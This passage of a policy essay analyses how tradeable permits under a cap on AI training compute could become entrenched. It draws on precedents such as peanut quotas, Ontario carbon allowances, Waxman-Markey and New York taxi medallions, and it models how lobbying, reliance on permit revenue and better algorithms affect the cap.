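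Congress ended peanut quotas in 2002 and paid their owners 55 cents a pound. Some thought this was too little, but the owners lost in court. The judges agreed that the quotas were property but held that Congress owed nothing, because a government programme had created their value and nothing in the law made them irrevocable. The owners pointed out that the old law had set price supports through the 2002 crop. The judges replied that the end date showed the programme was temporary and was not a promise to keep it going until then. A published schedule for free compute permits would probably be no more binding on Congress.

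Foreign investors can sometimes sue under a treaty instead. In May 2018 a trading company owned by Koch Industries bought about $30 million of carbon allowances, and that October Ontario cancelled them without compensation. Koch sought to recover the money under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because the allowances were not property under Ontario law, according to the Government of Canada's *NAFTA* page on the case. IISD's *ICSID tribunal rules that emission trading allowances do not constitute “protected” investments* reports that the tribunal thought Ontario had kept too much discretion for holders to have exclusive control of their allowances. But an English court had earlier treated European carbon allowances as property. A compute treaty should therefore define the legal status of permits and require every member to adopt the same wording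 in national law.

Koch lost everything it had paid at a public auction a few months earlier, and other bidders will have noticed. If bidders for compute permits expected a 5% chance of losing them without a refund, they would offer about $95 million instead of $100 million, which would cost the seller $300 million a year. Governments could avoid most of this loss by promising to refund the price of any unexpired permit they cancel. With one-year permits, the refund could never exceed one year's revenue.

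A clause saying that permits are not property does not stop holders from campaigning for compensation. Tobacco quota owners and New York's taxi drivers got help from politicians, regardless of what a court might have awarded them. Iceland's government doubted that it could take back fishing quotas without paying, even though the law said holders did not own them. The clause is still useful because it lets a government choose whom to help. It could repay a start-up that bought permits last year and pay nothing to a firm that got them for free.

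### Lobbying before the cap begins

Firms have the best chance of winning free permits before there is a cap, when its supporters need votes. In the invented market, an extra 1% of the permits is worth $60 million a year, or $600 million if the permits are permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent less than $2 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, so they could spend far more to get that 1% and still profit if they won it. If the free permits shrink to nothing over four years, the same 1% is worth only about $125 million.

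The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped most American greenhouse gas emissions, shows how much supporters of a cap may give away. Barack Obama had campaigned on auctioning every permit. The bill would have given away about 85% of them at first, with auctions gradually replacing free permits from the mid-2020s. The largest free share would have gone to local electricity companies, which would have had to use the value to help their customers. Oil refiners, heavy industry and owners of coal plants would also have received free permits.

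Giving permits away doesn't weaken a cap if the total is fixed, so supporters would much rather bargain over shares than over the limit. The House passed the bill by only seven votes, so the free permits may well have made the difference.

Free permits did not win the bill enough support in the Senate, though, and by 2010 both Congress and the White House had given up on it, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*. Negotiators of a compute cap could therefore offer free permits only in return for votes that would pass the treaty. They could also agree on a limit to the total free share before firms start to argue over their own.

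### When the seller needs the money

A public body that sells permits can become as attached to the existing cap as any firm. Suppose the cap is 50 units, the level at which annual revenue in the hypothetical market peaks at $6.25 billion. If safety researchers then found that training was more dangerous than anyone had thought, and inspectors recommended a cap of 20, adopting it would cut revenue to $4 billion. The seller would lose 36% of its income just when a tighter cap was most needed.

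New York's taxi regulator had a similar conflict of interest because it also auctioned medallions, and the city budget relied on the proceeds. According to Gotham Gazette, the agency stood to gain from high prices and ignored signs that the market was unstable. Its last three auctions raised about $359 million from 400 medallions just before the price collapsed.

The conflict would be worse if the money paid for a large dividend, because the dividend's recipients would become the most powerful incumbents. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Americans come to depend on payments from permit sales, so anyone proposing a cap that cut those payments would be asking voters to accept less income.

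One remedy is to separate the people who set the cap from the people who spend the money. Another is to pay out the average revenue of the past five years. After a cut from 50 units to 20, payments would fall by $450 million a year for five years instead of by $2.25 billion at once. The public body would need some savings to cover the difference and would still end up poorer, but nobody would have to choose between safety and that year's budget.

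### Better algorithms

A better algorithm can raise or lower the permit price, depending on how tight the cap is. Suppose a new method lets each unit do g times as much work, and buyers value the work itself as they did before. At a cap of Q units, they would pay g × (300 − 2gQ) million dollars for a unit. The permit price is that amount minus the supply price.

| Work done by each unit | Permit price, cap of 60 | Permit price, cap of 20 |
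|---|---|---|
| As before | $100m | $200m |
| Twice as much | $40m | $380m |
| Three times as much | none | $480m |

Under the looser cap, developers soon have nearly all the computing they want, so permits lose their value. Under the tighter cap, work is still scarce and each permit allows more of it. The model leaves out the new uses that better AI would bring. Those uses would raise prices in both columns.

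A falling permit price can therefore be a bad sign for safety. With the cap at 60 and each unit doing twice as much, developers do as much work as 120 units did before, which is more than they did without a cap. On the trend cited earlier, in which efficiency triples each year, efficiency would double within about eight months. To keep total work constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap to 30 units when efficiency doubled and to 20 when it tripled.

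Tightening the cap to keep pace with better algorithms would raise revenue. With efficiency tripled, a cap of 20 brings in $9.6 billion a year and a cap of 60 brings in nothing. A seller that wants revenue should therefore support these cuts, even though it would resist a cut made for any other reason.

Long-lived permits would make the cap harder to lower if each one covered a fixed amount of compute, because the regulator would have to cancel some of them. If governments do issue long-lived permits, they could make each one a share of whatever the cap is at the time, as Iceland did with fishing quotas. If the cap fell to 20, the holder of a sixtieth of it would get only a third of a unit, but at the new price that would be worth $160 million a year, up from $100 million.

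### Warning signs

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Lobbyists ask for longer permits rather than more of them | Firms want something they can sell, and later buyers will resist reform |
| Banks lend against permits beyond their expiry date | Lenders expect governments to renew them, and will want a rescue if they don't |
| Most holders lease their permits to other firms | The rent is going to landlords, and free permits are no longer protecting anyone's investment in training |
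| Governments postpone one step of a phase-out | Firms will plan on the next postponement |
| A budget counts on permit revenue several years ahead | The treasury has a reason to oppose changes to the cap |
| Officials advertise permits as a good investment | The seller is encouraging expectations that it may later have to pay for |
| The permit price drops although the cap hasn't changed | Better algorithms have loosened the cap, developers are training without permits, or a government is selling too many |
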